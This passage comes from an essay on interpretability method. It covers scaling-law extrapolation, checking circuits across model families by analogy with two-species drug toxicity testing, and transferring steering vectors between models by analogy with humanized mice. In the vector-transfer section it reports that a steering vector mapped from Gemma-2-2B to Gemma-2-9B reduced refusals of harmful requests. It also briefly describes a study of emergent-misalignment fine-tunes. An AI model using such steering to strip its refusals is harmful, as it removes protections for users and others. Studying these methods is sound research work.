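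Even the best-known trend in the field seems not to hold at every size. Researchers have long described a language model's loss as falling with size by a power law, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but the fall slows in very large models. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied 32 models whose sizes span five powers of ten and split the loss into three parts. The first depends on how highly the model ranks the right token, the second on how well its probabilities match its own pattern of errors, and the third on its overall confidence. Only the first followed a power law with any consistency. It made up nearly 90 per cent of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones, which would explain the slowdown.

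The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Across all the models, the first part fitted a power law only slightly better than the whole loss did (R² of 0.86 against 0.84 on Wikipedia text). For the Pythia models on web text, the whole loss fitted slightly better. But the arithmetic applies to any score with one part that changes with size and another that doesn't. For example, a score might start at 10, with 1 point staying fixed and the other 9 halving with every tenfold increase in size.

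| Powers of ten above the smallest model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 10 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 2.13 | 1.56 |
| Prediction from the first three | – | – | – | 1.85 | 1.06 |

The first three points look very close to a power law. Extending their average rate of decline over two more powers of ten gives a prediction about a third too low. A circuit score could easily behave like this, for example if one head always contributes part of the effect and the rest is spread over more heads as the model grows.

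A sensible rule is to extrapolate a trend no further than it has already predicted correctly. If a fit to Pythia models up to 2.8B parameters correctly predicts the result for the 12B model, which is about four times larger, that supports extrapolating by about the same factor again, to roughly 50 billion parameters. It gives little support to a prediction at a trillion parameters, especially since models of that size usually also differ from Pythia in design and training.

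### Flat trends, steady changes and switches

A mechanism can stay the same as model size increases, change gradually, or be replaced by another mechanism. Each pattern needs different evidence and supports different conclusions.

| Pattern | Evidence needed | What a researcher may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The whole interval for the slope lies within a margin chosen beforehand | A small model can stand in for the larger tested ones |
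| Steady change | The change exceeds the variation between seeds and predicts a left-out size | Estimates between the tested sizes, and a short way beyond them |
| Switch | Ablating one mechanism matters in small models, and ablating another matters in large ones | Separate claims about each group, with nothing carried across |

A slope that doesn't differ significantly from zero doesn't show that a trend is flat. Xun's interval of −0.60 to +0.87 would count as flat only if a change of 0.87 were too small to matter. The last step of the IOI circuit is a better candidate for a flat trend. The expected heads account for more than 70 per cent of the effect in every model from 160M to 2.8B. This evidence is causal, and a share of the effect doesn't automatically grow with the number of heads. To show that the trend is flat, someone would still have to decide how large a change would be negligible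 and measure the variation between seeds at the smaller sizes.

The greater-than circuits are the best candidate for a steady change with model size, but a correlation over six sizes isn't enough on its own to establish one. A first step would be to predict the circuit size at 6.9B and 12B from the smaller models, then measure it.

Researchers can easily miss a switch if they look only at averages. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. They then tested 80 runs at each size on sentences where the rules disagreed. Runs with three layers scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent by following the structure rule, and some scored 0 because they consistently followed the word-order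 rule. An average would show a change in accuracy, but not that the larger models had begun to apply definite rules.

A switch between mechanisms can also look like a steady decline if a researcher tracks only the mechanism found in the small model. Its score may fall gradually with size while another mechanism takes over and the model's performance stays level. Ablating the old mechanism, the suspected new one and then both together helps to distinguish a switch from a decline. If ablating either alone has little effect but ablating both destroys the behaviour, the larger model has both mechanisms, and either can produce the behaviour without the other.

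A trend among smaller models cannot rule out a change above the largest one tested. In Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning, for example, the smallest Qwen3 model's behaviour showed no sign of the mechanism that the 14B model uses to choose "an" before "accountant".

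## Adding a second model family, compared with testing drugs in two species

A finding that holds in every Pythia size may still depend on something all the Pythia models share, such as their training text, their tokenizer or the way they run attention and MLPs in parallel. Testing the finding in a second model family can show whether it does. Since the 1960s, drug developers have tested their drugs in two species for a similar reason, and their records allow a rough estimate of how much the second species adds.

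### The rule and its exceptions

Before giving a new drug to people, a developer usually gives repeated doses to a rodent, most often the rat, and to a non-rodent, most often a dog or a monkey. *Justification for species selection for pharmaceutical toxicity studies* (Prior, Haworth and colleagues, 2020) describes the international guidelines behind this practice. For small molecules, the chemically simple drugs in most pills, regulators generally expect tests in both kinds of animal. Species differ in how they absorb and break down a chemical and in how sensitive their organs are, so testing a species distantly related to the rat may reveal a danger that tests in rats missed.

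The main exception is for antibodies and other biological drugs. An antibody acts on one target protein, and in many animals it cannot bind to that protein. The guidelines therefore call for tests only in relevant species, meaning animals that have the target and are expected to respond to the drug as humans would. They discourage tests in other species because a drug that cannot act in an animal would look safe. If both a rodent and a non-rodent are relevant, the guidelines recommend using both.

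Prior and colleagues reviewed 172 drug candidates from 18 organisations. Developers had tested 97 per cent of the small molecules in both a rodent and a non-rodent, but had tested 65 per cent of the antibodies in only one species, a non-rodent. For one approved antibody, elotuzumab, no suitable animal existed, so the developer relied on laboratory tests without animals.

Companies also choose species partly out of habit. Those that used rats and dogs for small molecules mostly described this as their standard practice, and often had not considered other species. Their main reasons were existing background data, experience with similar compounds and what they thought regulators expected. Interpretability researchers keep using GPT-2 small for much the same reasons.

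### How much the second species adds

The best-known evidence comes from a survey of 12 drug companies, *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000). It covered 221 toxic effects that 150 compounds had caused in people during clinical trials. Each effect was serious enough to end development, limit the dose, require monitoring or restrict who could take the drug. The companies checked whether the compound had affected the same organ system in animals. Concordance, the share of human effects with such a match, was 71 per cent for all species together, 63 per cent for non-rodents and 43 per cent for rodents.

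If rodents and non-rodents had caught effects independently, the two together would have caught

1 − (1 − 0.63) × (1 − 0.43) = 0.79

or 79 per cent. The next table compares the paper's breakdown, which adds up to 70 per cent because of rounding, with what independence would give.

| Where the human effect also appeared | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 36% | 27% |
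| Non-rodents only | 27% | 36% |
| Rodents only | 7% | 16% |
| Neither | 30% | 21% |

Rodents caught 43 per cent of all the effects, but only 19 per cent (7 out of 37) of those that non-rodents missed, so the two groups tend to miss the same effects. Some of this is unavoidable, because no animal can report a headache or dizziness. At the other extreme, 10 of the 11 toxic effects on the blood appeared in both groups. Effects on some organs are easier to detect than others, but that doesn't fully explain the overlap. For liver effects alone, the two groups together caught 55 per cent, compared with the 65 per cent expected if their results were independent.

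The value of a second species also depends on which species is tested first. Adding non-rodents to rodents raised concordance from 43 to 70 per cent, while adding rodents to non-rodents raised it only from 63 to 70. Tests in rodents alone detected only one of 34 effects on the heart and circulation.

These percentages depend on a loose definition of a match. Participants in a workshop on the data had to assume that any disturbance of the same organ system counted, so diarrhoea in a dog might match nausea in a person. A stricter definition would lower all the percentages, just as requiring the same attention heads or connections would lower agreement between two language models.

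The two practices also differ in purpose. Safety testing treats a toxic effect in either species as a warning, whereas a researcher who claims that a mechanism is general needs to find it in both model families. An older study, described by Olson and colleagues, is more relevant to the second case. In 1962, Litchfield compared six drugs in rats, dogs and humans. Effects that appeared only in rats were rare in humans, and those that appeared only in dogs were slightly less rare. Effects that appeared in both rats and dogs also appeared in humans about 70 per cent of the time. Six drugs are a small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect if agreement between two species helps to predict effects in a third.

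### Why concordance says nothing about false alarms

Olson and colleagues collected only toxic effects that had occurred in people, so the 71 per cent concordance is the share of those effects that also appeared in animals. It is not the share of toxic effects in animals that also occur in people, because the data contain no drug that harmed animals but was harmless in humans. A test that labelled every drug toxic to every organ would have scored 100 per cent. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but collecting the missing data was impractical.

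Judging a test fully takes four figures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real human effects that the animals also showed. This is what Olson and colleagues measured.
- **Specificity** is the share of cases without a human effect in which the animals showed none either.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of animal effects that also occurred in humans.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of clean animal results that were followed by clean human results.

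In *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009) correctly argue that high sensitivity alone does not make a test predictive. They also say a medical test needs predictive values of at least 0.95 to be useful. That threshold is too strict for deciding what to investigate next, because even a modest change in the odds can matter there.

Another industry dataset does include false alarms. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 article on why drugs fail in trials, quotes the dataset's results as a sensitivity of 48 per cent, a specificity of 84 per cent, a positive predictive value of 43 per cent and a negative predictive value of 86 per cent. These figures imply that about 20 per cent of cases involved a human effect, so a positive animal result raised the chance of one from 20 to 43 per cent. A negative result raised the chance of no human effect only from 80 to 86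 per cent, so the negative predictive value is high mostly because human effects were uncommon.

Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because they don't depend on how common an effect is. For a positive result, the ratio is

sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.48 ÷ 0.16 = 3

which means that a positive animal result is three times as likely if the drug has the effect in humans as if it doesn't. Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, computed such ratios for 7,565 drugs. Monkeys had the highest median across organ systems, 4.18 for small molecules. Clean results in animals changed the odds very little for most effects. Liu and Fan had to estimate the number of true negatives, because no study looks for every possible effect, so their ratios are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

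Published success rates vary so much partly because studies measure success differently. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 publications and found rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Most of the publications had a high risk of bias. Some counted correct predictions, while others measured correlations or overlapping confidence intervals, so an average of their results would mean very little.

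The same gap can arise in interpretability. If researchers test a second family only for mechanisms they already believe in, they learn at best the test's sensitivity. They can estimate its specificity by also running the test where the mechanism should be absent, such as on random heads, scrambled inputs or models that cannot do the task.

### When a close relative misleads

Rats and mice are much more closely related to each other than to humans, yet they often differ in which chemicals give them cancer. *Inter-species comparisons of carcinogenicity* (Purchase, 1980) compared published results for 250 chemicals.

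| Result | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| Cancer in both rats and mice | 109 |
| Cancer in neither | 98 |
| Cancer in mice only | 21 |
| Cancer in rats only | 17 |
| Different result in another species | 5 |

A chemical that caused cancer in one species had about an 85 per cent chance of causing it in the other. But only 64 per cent of the chemicals that caused cancer in both did so in at least one of the same organs, so the broad finding that a chemical causes cancer carried over between species more often than the specific finding of where it does so. Shanks and Pyles (2007), in *Evolution and medicine*, cite two other collections with less agreement. In one, the results for mice and rats agreed on 67 per cent of 73 compounds. In the other, only 44 of 98 rodent carcinogens caused cancer in both species. The mix of chemicals strongly affects these percentages, since a list with many obvious carcinogens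 will show more agreement.

The antibody TGN1412 is a more serious warning. It activates T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to CD28, a protein on their surface. The part of CD28 outside the cell is the same in macaques as in humans, so macaques seemed the right test species, and they tolerated high doses. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received about one five-hundredth of a dose that had been safe in macaques. Within hours, all six had a massive immune reaction and their organs began to fail. All survived after intensive care.

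The probable explanation is that one group of memory T cells carries CD28 in humans but loses it in macaques. Both species had the same drug target, but in macaques the cells that could cause the harm lacked it. Macaques are the closest relatives of humans in routine drug testing, yet tests in them were misleading because researchers had checked the wrong kind of similarity. Two language models can likewise have the same design and equally strong induction heads, but later layers may use those heads in only one model. Only a causal test in each model would reveal the difference.

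### Where the two-species rule stands

Regulators have begun to ask whether the second species is still worth using. The most detailed answer concerns pesticides, for which European law requires a 90-day study in rats and another in dogs. A panel of the European Food Safety Authority reviewed 461 active substances in *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* (Coja, Adriaanse and colleagues, July 2026). Dogs were the more sensitive species for 107 substances when regulators set the amount a person can safely eat each day, and for 183 when they set the limit for people who work with the product.

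The panel then looked for ordinary explanations. It treated any difference of up to threefold between the safe doses as experimental and biological variation. It also allowed for gaps between the doses tested, studies longer than 90 days and body size. These factors explained the differences for 97 per cent of the 107 substances compared for the daily intake, leaving 3, and 95 per cent of the 183 compared for the worker limit, leaving about 9.

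A second species can matter for finding a danger even if it rarely changes a safety limit. Coja and colleagues asked whether dogs change the dose that regulators consider safe. Their result seems to conflict with the survey of drug companies, in which non-rodents caught many effects that rodents missed, because Olson and colleagues asked instead whether the animals showed trouble in the same organ as people. The survey also included monkeys.

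The panel proposes a sequence of checks to decide case by case whether a dog study is needed. A developer first compares how dog and human tissue break down the substance and considers how the substance causes harm. If dogs produce different breakdown products from humans, a dog study adds little. If this first step doesn't settle the question, the developer checks whether the rat is an adequate test animal and models how much of the substance reaches the blood in each species. In three of four case studies, the panel concluded with medium to high confidence that rat data would be enough. The panel's opinion doesn't change the law, so a dog study is still required by default.

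The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is moving in the same direction for medicines, and set out a roadmap in 2025 for reducing animal tests. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that a group of experts thought the roadmap had made a difference within a year, but that wider use and agreement between countries would be difficult. In September 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a rule clarifying that developers can use non-animal methods where appropriate. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) explains that the rule replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests", the wording that Congress adopted in December 2022. The new wording permits alternatives without banning animal studies. RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* reports that industry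 and laboratory groups want to keep some choice over when to use animals to test cancer drugs.

An apparent difference between two model families likewise needs to be checked against ordinary variation between seeds and between samples of prompts. After enough comparisons, it would also be worth counting how often the second family changed a conclusion.

### How much another model can tell us

Models of different sizes in one suite are like strains of one species. They can still differ a great deal, as strains can. Shanks and Pyles cite a common strain of laboratory mouse that is 126 times as resistant as another to one effect of oestrogen on sperm. But the models in a suite share a developer, data and basic design, so a mechanism that resulted from one of these in the first model will probably appear in the others.

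A formula from survey statistics shows how quickly related results stop adding information. If *n* results all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is as precise as an average of

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent results. Suppose that results within a suite have a correlation of 0.8. Eight sizes are then worth 1.2 independent models, and no number of sizes can be worth more than 1.25. Two models from different families with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.5. Nobody has measured these correlations for circuits, but Sun and Toneva's similarity scores, which were much higher within Pythia and GPT-2 than between them, suggest that the contrast is real.

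The same point can be put in terms of belief. Let "general" mean that most language models able to do a task use a certain mechanism, and suppose that a researcher who has found it in one model gives this a probability of 0.30. By Bayes' rule, after a success in another model,

new probability = 0.30 × *a* ÷ (0.30 × *a* + 0.70 × *b*)

where *a* is the chance of success if the mechanism is general and *b* is the chance if it isn't. For a sibling, meaning another size from the same suite, *a* might be 0.9 and *b* 0.8, because the shared recipe would probably produce the mechanism anyway. For an unrelated family, *b* might be only 0.3.

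| Model tested | Calculation for a success | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling size | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.56) | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Unrelated family | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.21) | 0.56 | 0.06 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why success in a sibling is weak evidence. Matching one success in the unrelated family would take ten sibling successes, even if the sibling results were independent, which they aren't. Failure in a sibling is more informative, since it lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.18. Siblings are also easy to test because the same code usually runs on all of them, so it makes sense to try them first and move to another family only if the finding survives.

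Different families are not fully independent either. Nearly all use transformers, and many train on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Suppose a third family also shows the mechanism. If its result were independent of the second family's, with the same *a* and *b*, the probability that the mechanism is general would rise from 0.56 to 0.79. If the third family shares much of the second's data, it might have a 0.6 chance of showing the mechanism even when the mechanism isn't general, and the probability would rise only to 0.66.

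*b* also depends on how strict the test is. If the test is so lenient that an unrelated model without the mechanism would pass 60 per cent of the time, a success raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.39.

### Choosing the second family

Replicating a finding is most informative when the second model family differs from the first in every way, but a failure to replicate is then hard to explain. If a result from Pythia doesn't hold in Qwen, the cause could be the training data, the tokenizer, the length of training or the model design. Comparing Pythia with OLMo or OLMoE raises the same problem, so it is best to add comparisons that change one factor at a time.

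| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | Training data, tokenizer, number of training tokens | The design: Mamba has no attention heads |
| Models within DataDecide | Design, sizes, training procedure | The training data, with 25 versions |
| OLMo 1B and OLMoE | Developer, parameters active for each token | Dense or mixture-of-experts design, and also data and training length |
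| Pythia and Qwen3 | Basic transformer design | Data, tokenizer, training length and details of the design |

Mamba processes text through a running memory instead of attention. Its first models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, were trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile using Pythia's tokenizer. They have no attention heads, so claims about heads don't apply to them, but claims about the steps of a computation still can. DataDecide is a set of models with up to 1 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI built to compare training data. Together, the first two rows separate the effect of design from that of data.

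A reasonable order is to test a distant family first. If the finding holds there, it has passed the harder test. If it fails, the comparisons that change one factor can show why. Whichever family comes next, three conditions apply:

1. **The model can do the task.** This is the counterpart of the rule on relevant species for antibodies.
2. **The sizes match.** Otherwise a difference between families could be a difference in size. Comparing two or three sizes in each family is better still.
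3. **The test is the same.** As with any new model, the researcher fixes the scores, thresholds and controls beforehand. Different tokenizers can split a name into several tokens, so the researcher should use only names that are single tokens in both.

### Circuits in six families

It is now easy to run one method on many model families. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used their software, CircuitKIT, to search for circuits in six models from different families on indirect object identification (IOI) and the greater-than task, changing only the model's name between runs. They used the same scoring method as Tigges and colleagues, but selected whole heads and MLPs instead of the connections between them.

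The table gives two scores for each circuit, where 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. For the patching score, components outside the circuit take their values from a contrasting prompt. For the ablation score, they are set to zero.

| Model | IOI, patching | IOI, ablation | Greater-than, patching | Greater-than, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
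| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

The method appears to have succeeded everywhere when judged by patching scores, but the ablation scores range from 0.24 to 1.00. Seth and colleagues attribute this spread to the known sensitivity of ablation tests to the values that replace the missing outputs. A family's score also changes with the task. Gemma has the lowest ablation score on IOI but does better than three of the other models on greater-than.

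These results show that the software works across families, but not that the families share a mechanism. CircuitKIT found each circuit separately and did not check what its heads do, so the IOI circuits could use different steps. Each circuit also kept about 70 per cent of the model's components, and so much of a model can unsurprisingly do a simple task. On IOI, Gemma's circuit did only 1.2 times as well as a random set of components of the same size. In the terms used above, *b* is close to *a* for this test, so passing it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether a mechanism is general.

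The stability figures also need to be compared with chance. When Seth and colleagues repeated each search on new samples of data, two circuits from the same model shared 80 to 92 per cent of the components found in either. By the same measure, two random selections of 70 per cent of a model's components would share about 54 per cent. The searches are still clearly more consistent than chance, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

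Even within one model, a search method can score well without finding the known mechanism. In a comparison of six methods on GPT-2 small, contextual decomposition scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation, but none of its top 15 components were among the 15 IOI heads used for comparison. The models in the cross-family test also range from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so they differ in size as well as family. To test for a shared mechanism, a researcher could start with CircuitKIT's circuits, match the model sizes more closely, and apply the tests for name-mover and S-inhibition heads in each family.

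### Where the comparison with drug testing breaks down

A toxicologist cannot observe how a dog given a drug would have fared without it, but an interpretability researcher can run the same weights on the same prompt with and without an ablation, as many times as needed. Differences between individual animals therefore have no counterpart within one model. The researcher can also inspect any part of the computation, so when a mechanism is missing from the second family, they can find out what that family does instead. This may be more useful than knowing that the original claim failed.

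Relatedness is harder to judge for models than for animals. Biologists can estimate that the rodent and human lines split about 70 million years ago, but many developers don't disclose their training data. One model may also have trained on text another generated, which would make the two families more alike even if they had different developers and designs.

The most important difference is that interpretability researchers can sometimes test the target model directly, while drug developers cannot begin with humans. To learn whether Llama-3.2-1B uses a particular circuit, it is better to test that model than any number of its relatives. A second family is needed when the target's weights are private, when the tests would cost too much at its size, or when the claim covers models not yet trained. In the last case, success in today's families supports the claim only as far as future models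 resemble them.

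## Moving parts of one model into another, compared with humanized animals

Besides testing a drug in a second species, developers can test it in animals that carry human genes or cells. Retrospective tests in mice with human liver cells showed the danger of a drug that had passed tests in ordinary mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. Interpretability researchers do something loosely similar when they move a vector from one model into another to see whether it has the same effect.

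### Putting human genes and cells into mice

One way to humanize a mouse is to replace some of its genes with the human versions and leave the rest of the animal unchanged. *Increasing Hematopoietic Stem Cell Yield to Develop Mice with Human Immune Systems* describes mice that make human growth factors for blood cells in normal amounts and in the right organs, so researchers can study what these proteins do in a living body.

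Researchers can also graft human cells into a mouse. An ordinary mouse would reject the cells, so researchers use strains with severe immune defects. *Development of animal models for emerging infectious diseases* explains that these mice lack adaptive immunity, the part of the immune system that learns to recognise foreign material. For grafts of blood-forming cells, Martinov, McKenna and colleagues (2021) add in *Building the Next Generation of Humanized Hemato-Lymphoid System Mice* that the human cells also need space to settle in and signals that support their growth.

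Mice with human blood-forming cells develop parts of a human immune system, so researchers can use them to study infections such as HIV. But according to *Humanized Mice as Unique Tools for Human-Specific Studies*, these mice lack human red blood cells and neutrophils, a common type of white blood cell, and make very few specific antibodies. Researchers can instead inject mature human immune cells, but according to the review *Patient-Derived Models of Liver Cancer to Inform Clinical Treatment Paradigms*, all mice that receive them develop a disease in which the injected cells attack the mouse.

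Some of these defects arise because the human cells live in a mouse's body. Several mouse growth factors have no effect on human cells, so some kinds of blood cell may develop poorly (*The Adult Livers of Immunodeficient Mice Support Human Hematopoiesis*). A strain called MISTRG has human genes for several growth factors. *A Monocytic Barrier to the Humanization of Immunodeficient Mice* reports that one group of human white blood cells engrafts ten times better in MISTRG mice than in a standard strain, but that the mice tend to become anaemic. *In vivo HSC transduction in humanized mice* notes that the human cells stay in the blood system, so these mice can't show whether a treatment would harm other human organs.

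For liver research, scientists graft human liver cells into mice. *Advancements in stem cell-derived hepatocyte-like cell models for hepatotoxicity testing* lists three common kinds of these mice, all of which can break down drugs as human livers do. They can reveal direct damage to human liver cells, but not damage caused by the immune system, because they have almost no immune system. *Establishment of Humanized Mice for the Study of HBV* describes mice that receive both human liver cells and human blood-forming cells.

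### Fialuridine

Fialuridine was a candidate drug against hepatitis B. In 1993, 15 patients began a six-month trial at 0.1 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. *TGN1412*, a history of failed trials, reports that an earlier pilot study gave the drug to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first found no liver damage. The first eight weeks of the new trial also went well, but the investigators had to stop it by week 13. Seven patients developed liver failure, which continued to worsen after they stopped taking the drug. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants.

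Animal tests had not revealed that fialuridine was toxic to the liver. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) lists doses that caused no significant abnormalities in those tests.

| Species | Daily dose (mg/kg) | Multiple of the highest human dose | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 12 | 90 |
| Monkey | 25 | 100 | 30 |
| Mouse | 50 | 200 | 90 |
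| Rat | 500 | 2,000 | 30 |

The monkey and rat studies were shorter than the two months or more that the damage took to appear in people, but longer studies didn't reveal it either. After the trial, researchers gave rats a similar dose for ten weeks and found normal liver enzymes, although lactate was raised, as it had been in the patients. The species probably differ because human mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, have a transporter protein that mouse mitochondria lack. This protein may carry the drug into the mitochondria.

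Xu and colleagues tested whether mice with human liver cells would have revealed the danger. The mice carried a viral gene in their own liver cells that makes a normally harmless drug, ganciclovir, lethal to those cells. The researchers gave a brief dose to clear space, then transplanted human liver cells. They measured how much of each liver had become human by the amount of human albumin, a liver protein, in the blood. Eight weeks after the transplant, they began giving the mice fialuridine.

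| Daily dose (mg/kg) | Days | Treated mice with human liver cells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 15 | One died and the rest were extremely lethargic; liver enzyme ALT at 726 units per litre |
| 100 | 17 | 6 | Weight loss; ALT at 235 |
| 25 | 14 | 6 | ALT and lactate raised (p = 0.0001 and 0.013) |
| 2.5 | 14 | 6 | ALT and lactate raised (p = 0.047 and 0.008) |

Mice without human cells tolerated the highest dose for 14 days, with ALT at 64. The evidence is stronger because, at the highest dose, mice with more human albumin had more lactate in their blood (a correlation of 0.86), and the damage was confined to the human parts of each liver.

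The lowest dose was ten times the highest human dose per kilogram, but mice need more of a drug per kilogram to reach a comparable exposure. For another antiviral, sofosbuvir, Xu and colleagues consider nine times the human dose per kilogram roughly equivalent to the human dose. By that standard, the mice showed signs of liver damage at about the dose that harmed the patients.

The researchers used sofosbuvir, which doesn't damage human livers, as a control and found no liver damage at either dose. At the higher dose, ALT stayed in the normal range, but its difference from untreated mice had a p-value of 0.052, close to the 0.047 for the positive result at the lowest fialuridine dose. Lactate separates the two drugs more clearly than ALT does.

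The researchers did this test 21 years after the trial, when they already knew which organ to examine and what damage to look for. They tested only one dangerous drug and one safe one, so they couldn't estimate how often the method misses a danger or raises a false alarm. A simpler test might also have worked. In another experiment done afterwards, cultured human liver cells were at least 20 times as sensitive to fialuridine as rat cells, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*.

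### The closest counterparts in neural networks

Interpretability has no established counterpart to a humanized mouse. The researchers who move vectors between models don't present their work that way, so the parallel is only an analogy, and it is imperfect in three ways:

- **The direction is usually reversed.** A humanized mouse contains a piece of the target, the human body. In most transfer experiments, a vector from a small, well-studied model goes into the larger model that researchers want to understand.
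- **A vector isn't an organ.** Transplanted liver cells bring their own machinery. A steering vector only pushes the activations, and the receiving model's later layers do the rest. It's more like injecting a mouse with a human hormone.
- **The target isn't spared.** Mice with human cells can replace a dangerous first test in people. To move a vector, a researcher needs the target's internal activations, so the method can't replace access to a closed model.

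*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) comes closer to a graft. It compares three fine-tuned models, labelled medical, finance and sports, that share three important attention heads. The researchers ran two models on the same text and replaced the outputs of these heads in one with those from the other. On a scale where 0 is the effect of the base model's heads and 1 is the effect of the receiving model's own, the transplants scored from 0.59 to 1.19. The medical model's heads scored lowest in the other two models, and they also had the smallest effect in their own. The heads may therefore have the same function at different strengths. But these models are fine-tuned versions of one model, similar enough that their heads can be swapped without translation.

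### Carrying a vector through a learned map

Separately trained models need a translation, because their activations differ in length and the same entry means different things in each. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B:

1. Run the same text, 10 million tokens, through both models and record the residual stream at one layer of each.
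2. Fit a matrix *A* and an offset *p* so that, as nearly as possible, activation in the large model = *A* × activation in the small model + *p*.
3. Compute a steering vector in the small model, as the difference between two average activations.
4. Send the vector through the map and add it to the large model's activations at a chosen strength.

The offset should disappear in the last step, because it cancels out of the difference:

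(*A* × *h*₁ + *p*) − (*A* × *h*₂ + *p*) = *A* × (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

Bello and colleagues' formula keeps *p*. If their code does too, every vector they moved contains the same extra push, whatever behaviour the vector was meant to produce.

The moved vector reduced refusals of harmful requests about as well as one computed in the large model. Bello and colleagues also compared the two vectors on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. The large model's preferences under one vector correlated with its preferences under the other at 0.73 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model strongly favours some answers with or without steering, and even two runs without steering would correlate perfectly. They didn't test random vectors, which would have shown how much of the correlation comes from the questions.

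In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between the activations of pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma models. They then ran the first part of one model, mapped its activations and finished the computation in the other. When Gemma-2-2B fed into the 9B model, the loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone. The map therefore lost much of what the later layers use.

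Chen and colleagues also moved vectors that make Gemma respond in another language. The moved vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. It worked more often for languages that are more common in text, so an average over languages would hide the failures.

### Larger models and other families

The largest test so far is Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*. Vitenko built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model less likely to interrupt its reasoning to express doubt, and moved it into three larger Qwen3 models. The table shows how much this direction shortened answers to maths questions. The last two rows are for a second direction, which is the average difference between activations before ordinary paragraphs and activations before paragraphs that begin with "Wait".

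| Direction added | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitenko's direction, moved from 1.7B | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Random directions, moved from 1.7B | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5%* |
| Average difference, moved from 1.7B | 22.0% | 30.6%* | not run |
| Average difference, computed in the larger model | 26.7% | 25.9% | not run |

\* Measured on a different set of questions.

Random directions sent through the same maps made answers longer, so neither the maps nor the size of the push explains the effect. The similar savings across sizes are weaker evidence, because Vitenko chose each model's strength partly to match the saving in the 1.7B model. The average difference gives the cleanest measure of how much of the effect is lost in a move, since the same method produced both versions. In the 8B model, the moved version kept 82 per cent of the effect (22.0 ÷ 26.7). Vitenko's direction also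 lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 6 percentage points in the larger models.

Vitenko also tried the reverse direction, which is closer to a humanized mouse. Vitenko mapped activations from the 8B and 30B models down to the 1.7B model, then used a tool trained on the 1.7B model to turn them into written descriptions. The descriptions correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.19) with the larger models' own tendency to doubt. They mostly described the text, which both the small and large models had processed. Studying a small model can therefore be a poor way to find what is distinctive about a large one.

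Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text and tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in all six directions between the models. To make the comparison fair, they scaled each steering vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

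Moved probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of the receiving model's own probes. Moved steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. The maps may account for part of this gap, since they fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Still, claims that two models represent the same information seem more likely to hold across families than claims that they respond equally to the same steering.

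Success also varies between pairs of models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) moved vectors for six emotions between models that process images and text. Maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs were enough for some pairs but didn't help others.

### How a map can create the effect

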